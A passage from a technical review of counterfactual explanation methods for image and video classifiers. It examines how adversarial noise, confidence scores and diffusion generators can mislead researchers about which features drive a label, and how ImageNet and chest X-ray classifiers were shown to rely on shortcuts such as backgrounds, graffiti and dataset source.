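In the example with 150,528 values, an attack limited to 1/255 per value can move the score by 11.8. Adversarial training penalises this sensitivity, and shrinking the weights of the many pixels that each carry little evidence can reduce the loss. Flipping the label then takes a larger change, concentrated where the evidence is strong, which people are more likely to recognise as a feature. Wang and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which plain attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers produced meaningful changes. Boreiko and colleagues turned this into a method for counterfactual edits. Augustin and colleagues blame the noisier gradients of ordinary classifiers for the meaningless edits that diffusion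 methods often produce. In their 2026 paper on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues still name adversarial noise as a frequent result of gradient-based search.

Readable edits from a robust classifier can still show a shortcut. Adversarial training only guards against changes within its perturbation budget, and a solid watermark is far outside that budget. Wang and colleagues trained their action classifier adversarially, and it still mistook stepping back for kicking. The training didn't make every attack readable either. The classifier was somewhat robust, getting 54.2% of unaltered clips right and 35.8% under a PGD attack, but the pattern PGD added still looked like noise. Finally, adversarial training produces a different classifier, whose edits may be easier to read than the ordinary network's but don't explain the ordinary network.

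### An attack that outscores the readable edit

Wang and colleagues also compared PGD with their own editing method, BTTF, on a classifier without adversarial training. The classifier assigns one of eight emotions to short clips of faces. It gets 98.9% of test clips right, but its accuracy falls to zero under a ten-step PGD attack with an L2 budget of 20. Spread evenly over the 12.6 million values in the classifier's input, that budget allows a change of about 0.006 per value, which is small even if the values only range from 0 to 1.

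| Measure | BTTF | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SSIM | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| FID | 19.03 | 0.68 |
| FVD | 275.44 | 0.53 |

The attack wins on every measure, though its changes look like noise and BTTF's look like moving faces. Apart from the flip rate, the measures compare the edited clips with the originals in different ways:

- SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of matching frames. Identical frames score 1.
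- LPIPS passes matching frames through an image network (here AlexNet) and measures how far apart their internal features are. Identical frames score 0.
- FID collects the features of all the original frames and all the edited ones, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each collection and measures the gap between the two. Lower is better.
- FVD does the same with features that also capture movement.

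An unedited clip would score perfectly on these four measures and fail only on flip rate. The attack changes the clip almost as little, and because the classifier has no robustness, the attack's faint pattern is enough to flip the label. BTTF has to redraw the mouth and eyes over many frames to show a different emotion, and every visible movement lowers its scores. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with emotion, since the generator redraws the whole clip from the first frame onwards.

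The measures are more useful when bad edits damage the picture. Wang and colleagues also adapted image methods to synthetic clips in which an object moves up, down, left or right. Two of the adapted versions flipped every clip, while BTTF flipped 97%, but the best FVD among all the adapted versions was 682, compared with 250 for BTTF. FVD can detect visible damage, but it can't show when a clean-looking clip contains no meaningful change.

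Wang and colleagues accept that none of these measures captures meaning, and they call for new ones that match human perception. They judged BTTF's edits to be meaningful by looking at example clips. But when a classifier has zero robust accuracy, the visible change in a clip may not be what flipped the label. The clip can show a new expression and also contain a faint pattern from the generator, and that pattern might cause most of the change in the classifier's output.

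Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that confidence can also fail to distinguish between readable edits. BTTF normally starts by adjusting the generator's noise until it roughly reproduces the original clip, then searches for the target class. Wang and colleagues left out the first stage when editing a "salute" clip towards "cheer". With that stage, the actor stays in place and raises both arms; without it, the actor steps to the right first. The classifier gave both clips a confidence of 0.98. Someone who saw only the second clip might conclude that the sidestep helps to make a cheer. As with Freiesleben's loan applicant, an unnecessary change looks like a reason. This is only one pair of clips, but it shows that two edits can receive equal confidence even when one includes an unnecessary change.

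### High confidence without a recognisable object

A classifier can be highly confident that an image belongs to a class even when the image looks nothing like it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random images, mutated them and kept whichever got the highest confidence for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had images for every digit that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of them looked like digits.

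The search was less successful with AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet. When the search mutated pixels independently, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 classes reached 99%. When it mutated a small formula that drew regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

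The regular patterns contained features associated with their classes. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A search for high confidence only needs features that distinguish one class from the others, and these can include shortcuts such as water as well as class features such as stitching. Removing some of the repeated elements lowered confidence slightly in many of the images, which suggests that repeating a cue had raised it.

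Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network with the fooling images as a separate class. The network learned to recognise those images, but the search still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took real photographs and repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, they kept 5% of the pixels, about 50 per image. One network classified 92.48% of these remnants correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full images, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people shown remnants of 100 images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier is highly confident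 of a class based on pixels in which people see nothing relevant.

To test whether the networks were simply overconfident, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone. These reached 92.49% accuracy on the remnants of test images, while networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only about 50%. The researchers conclude that the remnants contain real statistical signals from the dataset. But a network that had processed the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may reveal that network's answer. Without new training, networks also correctly classified only 26% to 29% of the remnants made for another network.

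On ImageNet, the remaining pixels were easier to interpret than the meaningless dots the same method had left on small images. The Inception v3 network needed 9% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. For "pizza" the pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. These are likely shortcuts. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also overinterpreted, which is another sign that robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee reliance on class features.

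These networks are old, but newer ones behave similarly in part. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the original label in 15 image classifiers. On average, these sets covered from 5% of the image for the largest ConvNext and EVA models, which are among the more accurate, to 25% for an Inception model. The sets only had to keep the same top label, sometimes with very low confidence, so the result is weaker than Carter and colleagues'. Small sets may still be meaningful, since earlier tests of the method found that they nearly always overlap the object. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images, but Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, so the size of the set is not a reliable sign of an error.

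*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) likewise finds that different architectures often need different regions of the same image. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) repeated the fooling experiment on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. A single unrecognisable image could get top scores for many texts, including related ones that the search for the image hadn't used.

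### What confidence does establish

A confident flip shows that the classifier gives the edited image the target label. That is enough to demonstrate some failures. For example, if a face plainly isn't smiling and the classifier assigns "smiling" a 98% probability, the classifier is wrong about that face, whatever the cause.

High confidence also means that the score is well past the boundary, at about 3.9 for 98% compared with zero for 50%. The image itself can still be close to the boundary. In the example with 150,528 values, undoing about 60% of the one-step shifts changes the classifier's 99.9% prediction back to the original label.

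A classifier's confidence is more informative on an image that no search has adjusted. When Jeanneret and colleagues photographed an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, the classifier's "smiling" label was new evidence, because nobody had altered the photograph to produce it. A second classifier that was not used in the search can provide an independent check on the edit itself.

Better calibration doesn't remove the circularity. A classifier is calibrated if, among images to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% really have that label. Calibration therefore describes averages over ordinary images. If a calibrated classifier gives 99% confidence to a million photographs, about 10,000 of them are errors, and a search that raises confidence while leaving the mouth unchanged selects for such errors.

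A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 4 drops from 98.2% confidence to 88.1%. But a score of zero, where the label flips, stays at zero, so the same edits flip the label and only the reported confidence changes. Calibration can also fail on unusual inputs. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked three vision-language models, all now outdated, to state their confidence on corrupted images. Their stated confidence fell as the corruption increased but remained too high.

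A researcher can learn more by applying the edit in small steps and plotting the classifier's confidence at each one than by comparing only the original and final images. In the example with light on the cheek, the label would flip at 0.05 and flip back before 0.16, which would reveal a local quirk. A steady rise in confidence suggests that the classifier responds to the change over a wider range.

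But a steady rise doesn't show what kind of change the edit makes. Applying the one-step pixel shift gradually gives a perfectly smooth curve because its score is linear, and slowly making a watermark bolder does too.

A bumpy confidence curve doesn't prove that an edit is meaningless either. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that adding real evidence can lower a classifier's confidence or change its label. In a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the right label, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. In a different photograph, the classifier had about 76% confidence when shown part of a washbasin but only 60% when shown the whole picture.

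The curve is most useful when a researcher chooses the change beforehand, such as raising only the corners of the mouth, and applies it step by step to faces that no search has altered. If confidence rises across many of these faces, that is evidence that the classifier responds to the mouth, because nobody selected the change or the faces for their effect on the score.

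## Changes that come from the generator rather than the classifier

The classifier determines whether an edited image gets the target label, but the generator produces the image and can add changes that weren't needed to flip the label. If a man's hair turns blond and his facial features also soften, the image alone doesn't show whether the classifier or the generator caused the softening.

Oueslati and colleagues give the formula that divides the work in a diffusion model guided by a classifier. Each denoising step follows the direction

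$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y')=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y'\mid x)$$

The last term comes from the classifier and points towards images that it assigns to the target class $y'$ with higher confidence. The term before it comes from the generator and points towards images that resemble the generator's training data, regardless of what the classifier responds to. Some methods add a text prompt or a second classifier. Converting an image into the generator's internal format and back changes the image further.

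### A prompt that names the target class

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) edits photographs with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Given a caption such as "an image of a dog at the beach", it finds the noise from which the model reproduces the photograph. It then replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses the original's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. It uses the classifier only after this swap, in a 20-round search that adjusts the noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt to raise the classifier's confidence in "cat" while keeping the background close to the original.

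The prompt acts through the noise prediction. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in an image $z$ twice, once with the prompt $C$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z,C)+w\,\bigl(\epsilon(z,C)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

This formula doesn't include the classifier, so if Stable Diffusion usually generates cats with green eyes, the edited animal may get green eyes even if eye colour doesn't affect the classifier's output.

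The classifier does influence DiG-IN's edits. In one example, changing the breed name in the prompt from "Walker hound" to "redbone" produced a dog that the classifier scored at 0.00 confidence for redbone, and the later optimisation raised this to 0.99. When Augustin and colleagues ran DiG-IN with four different classifiers from the same prompts, the edits differed visibly, most likely because of the classifiers. Features that all four edits share are harder to attribute, because they could have come from the prompt.

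An edit can also fail because of the prompt. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog and drew a person instead. The optimisation restored the background but could not produce the dog.

One control is to use the same class-neutral prompt for every target, such as "an animal at the beach", or no prompt at all. If the green eyes still appear, the class name wasn't needed to produce them. DiG-IN also adjusts the prompt's encoding during the search, so even with a neutral prompt, the encoding could still move towards "cat", but the classifier's gradient would have caused that.

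### Gradients from a second classifier

DVCE, the earlier method from the same group, uses a diffusion model trained without class labels. Augustin and colleagues chose this so that all class-specific features would come from the classifier they wanted to explain. But the gradient of an ordinary classifier barely changed the images, so DVCE also uses a robust classifier.

They combine the two with a cone projection. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier to be explained and $r$ the gradient of the robust one. DVCE draws a cone around $v$ that includes every direction within 30° of it. If $r$ lies inside the cone, DVCE follows $r$ itself. If $r$ lies outside, DVCE projects it onto the edge of the cone, in the direction

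$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\lVert r_\perp\rVert}$$

where $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ at right angles to $v$. A small step within 30° of $v$ always raises the confidence of the classifier being explained.

Such a step can still change features that the classifier being explained doesn't use. For example, if that classifier responds only to the watermark and the robust classifier responds only to the mouth, their gradients are at right angles, so $u$ moves the watermark by 0.87 and the mouth by 0.5. The edited face starts to smile, although the mouth has no effect on the classifier being explained.

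On a real photograph, the robust classifier may account for even more of what a viewer sees, because its gradient contains recognisable shapes, while much of an ordinary classifier's gradient is faint noise that the generator tends to remove. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that the ordinary classifier's gradient alone hardly changed the images.

The generator also affects comparisons between classifiers. Augustin and colleagues used DVCE on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers and noticed that, for "church" and "stupa", all three seemed to rely mainly on the shapes of roofs and towers. But all three sets of edits used the same robust classifier and the same generator, which could also explain the agreement. Repeating the edits with a different robust classifier would help test that explanation.

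Later methods, including the one in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, don't use the second classifier. DiG-IN instead averages the ordinary classifier's gradient over 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy copies of the image.

### Blond hair and apparent gender

Even without a prompt or a second classifier, correlations in the generator's training data can shape an edit. Suppose 15% of the faces it learned from are blond women and 1% are blond men, and the classifier responds only to hair colour, so it gives both groups the same score. If the generator starts from pure noise, guidance towards "blond" will produce women 15 times as often as men, because $p(x)$ is 15 times as large for them. An edit starts from a partly noised photograph, which preserves some of the original face, so this bias is weaker. Still, a dark-haired man may come out with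 blond hair, make-up and softer features, although only the hair affected the label.

A classifier that does rely on gender can lead to the same edited image, and one trained on CelebA may rely on gender because blond men are rare in that dataset. Both explanations can be true, since the generator and the classifier often learn from the same dataset. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes unintended changes to methods that neglect spurious correlations in the generation process.

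The generator's correlations can also suppress a change. If its training data contain hardly any women with beards, the generator may fail to draw one even when the classifier's gradient pushes the edit toward a beard. Someone who sees only the failed edit might then wrongly conclude that a beard on a woman's face has no effect on the classifier. The risk may be larger for methods such as C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, which builds the classifier into the generator and is meant to respect correlations between features. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* makes the related point that a highly realistic image may hide the evidence the classifier used.

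Swapping the classifier would help to settle whether the generator or the classifier makes men look more feminine when an edit turns their hair blond. A researcher keeps the generator, photographs and random noise the same, but guides the edits with a classifier trained on faces in which hair colour and gender are unrelated. If men still come out looking more feminine, the generator is probably responsible. If they don't, the original classifier's gradient was probably driving the change.

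The other experiment tests the original classifier directly, so it is more useful for learning how that classifier behaves. It needs four versions of each face: the original, one with only the hair changed, one with only the apparent gender changed, and one with both changed. If changing gender alone raises confidence in "blond" across many faces, the classifier relies on gender, even if the generator caused the gender change in the first edit.

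This requires a generator that can change one attribute without the other. Bender and colleagues used a separate network to measure edited faces and found that DiDAE's edits mostly changed either hair colour or gender, not both. A generator can therefore learn to vary the two attributes separately, at least approximately, if the method specifies which one to change.

### What encoding and decoding lose

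Many generators encode an image or video into a compressed version, edit that version, and decode the result back into pixels, usually with some loss of detail. Finding the noise that reproduces a given photograph can lose more detail. Bender and colleagues note that DDIM inversion, a common technique for this, smooths the image. For their main results, they use a technique that stores the noise needed at every step and so reproduces the original exactly.

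These losses matter when a network relies on fine detail. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *LD-ViCE*, edited heart ultrasound videos for a network that estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The network was less accurate on videos that they had encoded and decoded without editing. Their encoder, which had not been adapted to medical footage, removed details that the network used.

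In the same study, most of the visual change, as measured by FVD, came from the encoder and decoder rather than from the guided edit. The edited videos had an FVD of 412 when compared with the originals, but only 47 when compared with reconstructions, which are encoded and decoded copies of the originals. Researchers should therefore check what the classifier predicts for the reconstruction as well as for the original, because if the reconstruction already gets the target label, the guided edit didn't cause the flip.

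### Undoing the faint changes

LD-ViCE includes a more informative control, an unguided reconstruction. The method encodes a clip, adds noise and removes it in up to 15 steps, using the target network's gradient at each step. It then denoises the same noisy clip from the same random seed without that gradient. The second result shows which details the generator loses or redraws without any influence from the target network.

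Varshney and colleagues use this reconstruction to clean up the edit. For each pixel, they add up the differences between the edited clip and the reconstruction over the three colour channels. If the total is at or below a threshold $t$, they restore the pixel from the original clip:

$$x_{\text{final}}=M\,x_{\text{edit}}+(1-M)\,x_{\text{orig}},\qquad M=\mathbb{1}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_{c}|x_{\text{edit}}-x_{\text{recon}}|>t\Bigr]$$

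They tested this on 7,847 clips of facial expressions, with a classifier for seven emotions, and on 1,288 heart videos. The heart network estimates ejection fraction, which is a number rather than a label, so they set each video's target to 35% if the network's original estimate was healthy (at least 50%) and to 60% otherwise. They used R-squared to measure how closely the network's new estimates matched the targets, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

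| Threshold | Faces: flip rate | Heart videos: R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | – | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 0.04 | – | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | – |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | – |

Varshney and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.10 for faces and 0.02 for hearts. At those thresholds, about a fifth of the face edits no longer reached the target class. The heart edits still landed close to their targets despite the drop in R-squared. Their average miss grew from 0.29 to 3.07 percentage points, compared with the 25 points between the two targets.

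The most likely explanation is that some of the flips depended on faint, scattered changes. Restoration removes only small differences, and the flip rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. In Varshney and colleagues' examples, the unrestored face edits also change irrelevant places, such as the area around a microphone. But this explanation is an inference, and it doesn't mean that a fifth of the edits were adversarial. A real smile includes faint shading on the cheeks, and Varshney and colleagues say that a high threshold removes some changes that matter to the classifier.

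The drop has two other possible causes. Restoration creates seams between original and redrawn pixels, which might disturb the classifier. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because FVD was worst at a threshold of 0.03, where 99% of the face edits still worked, and best at 0.10, where only 79% did. The second cause is harder to rule out. The restored pixels come from the original clip, so they also bring back detail lost in encoding, and that loss may have contributed to some of the flips. Pasting in pixels from the unguided reconstruction instead would leave that detail out and remove only the faint changes due to guidance.

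LD-ViCE also puts the target class in its prompt, for instance "showing a social setting with a happy expression". Without the prompt, the flip rate stayed at 1.00, FVD rose slightly from 28.1 to 29.3, and R-squared for the heart videos stayed at 1.00, so the prompt wasn't needed to reach the target. But Varshney and colleagues had set the prompt's strength low, so its influence was already weak. These averages also don't measure whether the same parts of the face changed with and without the prompt.

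The generator may also fail to draw the target even when it is named. Varshney and colleagues edited a few clips of everyday actions. They tried, for example, to turn "pouring something into something" into pouring until it overflows. The container looked fuller, but no liquid clearly spilled. They report that such edits often got the target label with high confidence anyway, and suspect that the classifier relied on the background or on biases in the dataset. Faint changes like those in the face videos could also explain the labels.

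### Is guidance from the target classifier enough?

Wang and colleagues consider BTTF's edits faithful because, they say, the target classifier alone guides the search. The initial reconstruction of the original clip and a penalty for changing the frames' colour statistics also guide it. But only the classifier receives the target class, so the method does remove the influence of prompts and second classifiers.

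Correlations and losses in the generator remain even when the classifier provides all the guidance. In the example with 15% blond women and 1% blond men, the edit can still change the person's apparent gender when the classifier responds only to hair. BTTF's generator could do the same, since its fine-tuning footage may contain the same correlations as the classifier's training data, and the fixed first frame further limits what it can generate. DiME and ACE also take their class information only from the target classifier, yet Bender and colleagues show sample edits in which both flip the "blond" label through faint, low-contrast changes. The claim by Wang and colleagues is therefore too strong.

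Guidance isn't necessary for a faithful edit either, because a researcher can test the finished image. DiDAE uses a linear approximation of the classifier to decide which way to move a concept, but no gradients from the classifier itself. Bender and colleagues then run the classifier itself on the decoded image, and re-encode that image to check whether the intended concept moved in the requested direction.

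They tried this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. They had filtered its training photographs so that a water jet would predict "fireboat". The linear approximation predicted 444 flips from changing the water jet. In the decoded images, the real classifier changed its label 109 times, and re-encoding confirmed the intended change in 92 of those cases. In the other 17, the water-jet measurement had not moved as requested, so something else in the image probably caused the flip. Another concept, automatically named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only 4 confirmed ones.

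Re-encoding, as used here, checks only the concept the researcher meant to change. On a classifier for railway cars, edits meant to change the rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene, but such an edit still passes if the measurement for tracks moves in the intended direction. Comparing all the concepts before and after the edit would show what else changed. Using a separate encoder to measure the result would also make the check more independent, because DiDAE's decoder is trained to follow the same encoder that later does the measuring.

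An image reconstructed without classifier guidance can provide a baseline for this comparison. If a face already looks smoother or younger in the reconstruction, the guidance didn't cause that change. But this baseline would miss the generator's contribution when turning a dark-haired man blond also makes him look more feminine. The generator shifts his appearance that way only once his hair starts to turn blond, and without guidance it stays dark. Detecting this effect therefore requires swapping the classifier.

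## What edits of images have shown about backgrounds, artefacts and medical scans

Some researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, as Delzer and Bender did with the watermark, so they know the right answer in advance when they check whether edits reveal it. Others edit images for a classifier trained on ordinary data and look for cues that nobody planted. Cues found this way matter more in practice, but confirming them requires evidence beyond the edits, because the generator may have added the suspicious detail.

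### Shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

Many of the known cases come from ImageNet. When Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to edit photographs towards "tench", a freshwater fish, human faces and hands appeared. Many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Edits towards "white shark" added the cages that protect divers, which are common in that class's photographs. Boreiko and colleagues had already found both cues with a different editing method.

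These edits targeted an adversarially robust classifier, so no second classifier guided them. But the generator was also trained on ImageNet photographs, so it could still have added an angler's hands once a tench began to appear.

Augustin and colleagues also found that the robust classifier and two ordinary ones relied, to varying degrees, on two new cues. Flowers raised the confidence in "bee" when the picture had no bee, and a tiger's face raised the confidence in "tiger cat". The flowers are a typical shortcut, since bees often take up less of a training photograph than the flowers around them. The tiger's face became a cue because of labelling errors. Some training photographs labelled "tiger cat" show actual tigers, which have their own class in ImageNet.

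DVCE's robust helper could have added the flowers to the edits for the two ordinary classifiers. Using other robust classifiers as the helper changed the edits about as little as a new random seed did, but those classifiers were also trained on ImageNet and may have learned the same association.

### Real photographs that contain only the cue

Testing a classifier on a real photograph of flowers without a bee avoids the problem, because no generator is involved. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test across all of ImageNet. They call a cue "harmful" if it is enough to produce the class label when the class object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

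To find candidates, they split a robust classifier's score for each class into parts. The layer before the output holds 2,048 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the weighted numbers vary most among a class's training photographs. The score for class $k$ can then be written as

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

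where $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of component $l$. One of the hummingbird components responded to feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues then started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase a single component. Unlike a photograph, a grey image contains no features that the edit could merely strengthen. If a feeder appeared without a bird, and the classifier was confident that the image showed a hummingbird, the feeder was a likely shortcut. One researcher reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, also looking at the training photographs that activated them most. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

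To test real images, they searched 9 million photographs for strong examples of a cue and kept those where the class object was absent but the robust classifier and three ordinary ones all gave the class label. This produced 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the cue was graffiti. The four classifiers also labelled eucalyptus and other plants "koala". Some of the feeders in the "hummingbird" photographs had bees on them, but the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an available label.

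This is strong evidence that the cues can determine the label in ordinary classifiers. It doesn't show how often they do, since a search through 9 million photographs can find dozens of mistakes even for a weak cue.

To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They measured how often a classifier gives a real test image of the class higher confidence than a photograph with only the cue. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is chance. The robust classifier averaged 0.630. A large ConvNeXt model scored 0.803, or 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate labels for feeders, flags and eucalyptus. The robust classifier's low score is partly due to how the photographs were chosen, because it was one of the four classifiers used to select them and each photograph had to fool at least two of the four.

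### Editing the cue instead of the label

In DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues changed a suspected cue directly instead of searching for an edit that would change the label. They raised or lowered the activity of one neuron in an ImageNet classifier while keeping the animal in the photograph nearly the same. One neuron responded to sand. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, strengthening the sand raised the classifier's confidence in the right label from 0.93 to 0.99, while removing the sand lowered it to 0.04. Similarly, removing dry grass from a photograph of a prairie chicken lowered confidence from 0.87 to 0.01.

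The edits show that the crab wasn't enough to produce the label without the sand. They don't show whether sand is enough without a crab, so they don't support Augustin and colleagues' claim that this strongly suggests the sand or grass alone would produce the label.

They did test this directly for "great white shark", using a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had flagged. When they increased it in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, the surface of the water changed and the label became "great white shark", although no shark appeared and the boat and alligator were still visible. Confidence was only 0.29 and 0.41, so water was a weaker cue here than sand had been for the crab. A component for "fireboat" had a larger effect, raising confidence in that label from 0.00 to 0.97 on a photograph of a grey whale. Some increase was to be expected, because each component is a term in the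 class score, but the shark edits show that it can happen without a visible shark.

DiG-IN also revealed a mistake unrelated to the background. A CLIP classifier, which compares a photograph with the written names of the classes, labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts "steel arch bridge". Edits towards "viaduct" changed the shape of the arch, and in one case confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99. The classifier seems to have separated the classes by the arch rather than by whether the bridge was steel. Augustin and colleagues think the cause is the way CLIP encodes class names of several words. The classifier made the same error on real photographs of stone arch bridges from another collection.

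### Ranking concepts by verified flips

In all these studies, a person had to notice the cue. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues automated more of the search for cues by extending DiDAE, their method for editing one concept at a time. The extended version ranks the concepts in a large dictionary by how often changing each one flips a classifier's label.

For ordinary photographs they used an existing dictionary of 6,144 concepts. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each image encoding as a combination of a few directions. Another program named the directions automatically. The ranking has four steps:

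1. Approximate the classifier by a sparse linear model over the dictionary. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the strengths of all the concepts and $y_i$ the difference between the classifier's scores for the two classes. The method finds the weights $\beta$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\beta^\top a_i+b-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

   The last term sets most of the weights to zero. The concepts with non-zero weights are the candidates.

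2. Move one candidate concept as far towards the other label as DiDAE allows. Continue only if the linear model predicts a flip.

3. Decode the result into an image and run the real classifier on it.

4. Encode the new image again. Count a verified flip if the real classifier changed its label and the concept moved in the intended direction.

The last two steps ruled out most of the predicted flips for the fireboat's water jet. The classifier also doesn't have to use the same features as the dictionary. The dictionary describes CLIP encodings, while the railway-car and boat classifiers use features from another network, DINOv3.

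Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on four classifiers, three of which had a shortcut that they knew about beforehand.

| Task | Known shortcut | Highest-ranked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the number 128 in synthetic images | The number 713 (planted) | 128 and 713; all others had no verified flips |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet (planted) | Water jet |
| Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | Two changes to the animal, then three to the surroundings |
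| Freight car or passenger car | None assumed | Car body, tracks, graffiti |

The number task was the easiest, because the network behind its dictionary had been trained to recognise those numbers.

Planting the water jet as a shortcut took more work. A classifier trained on all the boat photographs got at least 99.6% of held-out images right, which left almost no errors to find. Bender and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. On unfiltered test photographs, it was right on 98.8% of those with a jet and 93.4% of those without, which suggests that it relied on the jet. The ranking put the water jet first among thousands of concepts. But they had filtered the photographs with the same dictionary direction that the ranking was meant to identify. A shortcut that doesn't match any single direction would be harder to detect.

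The crocodile and lizard photographs come from NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings. Changing one concept often did not flip the label, so each edit weakened one concept and strengthened another. Some edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the combinations of animal and surroundings, was only 57%, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests that it did not rely mainly on the animal, even though changes to the animal ranked above changes to the surroundings. The number of verified flips is therefore a poor measure of a concept's importance. It also depends on how well the generator can draw the change and how much the concept can change in each photograph.

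### Rail tracks without a train

Bender and colleagues made their main discovery with the railway-car classifier, which they trained on unfiltered ImageNet photographs. Only four concepts produced verified flips. The top concept, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the car, as did another called "travelling". The paper's first author judged the edits and counted both concepts as class features. "Tracks" ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti ranked third.

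The graffiti shortcut has more support than the track shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the graffiti shortcut with another method and confirmed it on real photographs without freight cars. The track shortcut was a new finding, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the edits and a retraining experiment.

The edits also showed that the concept's name, "tracks", was misleading. The concept was a central view down a railway line receding into the distance, rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Often the view contained no railway car, and the classifier still labelled it "freight car". Someone who trusted the name might have collected more photographs of passenger cars on rails, when the camera position was at least part of the problem.

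An image of empty railway track is hard to interpret, though, because it shows neither a freight car nor a passenger car and the classifier has only those two labels. If an edit removes a passenger car and leaves a view of the tracks, the label may flip because the classifier associates the tracks with "freight car" or because the evidence for "passenger car" is gone. Adding the same view behind an unchanged passenger car would distinguish between these explanations.

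For the retraining check, Bender and colleagues added images with edited tracks to the training data under their original labels and trained the classifier a little further. Its average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. An improvement would be expected if the classifier had been relying on the tracks and now did so less.

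The reported gain of 0.8 percentage points could come down to about one photograph. Before retraining, the classifier got one of 28 freight cars with tracks wrong, and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that freight car would add 0.9 points and correcting that passenger car would add 1.5. With only one error among the 17 passenger cars, the tracks rarely outweighed a visible car. They look like a plausible but weak shortcut, and the case for graffiti is stronger.

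### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told the university's Allen School of computer science (2021) that such data let a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

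DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 radiograph classifier. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their more than 112,000 negative images came from a single US hospital. The classifier lost half its predictive performance on images from a Spanish region. A classifier trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

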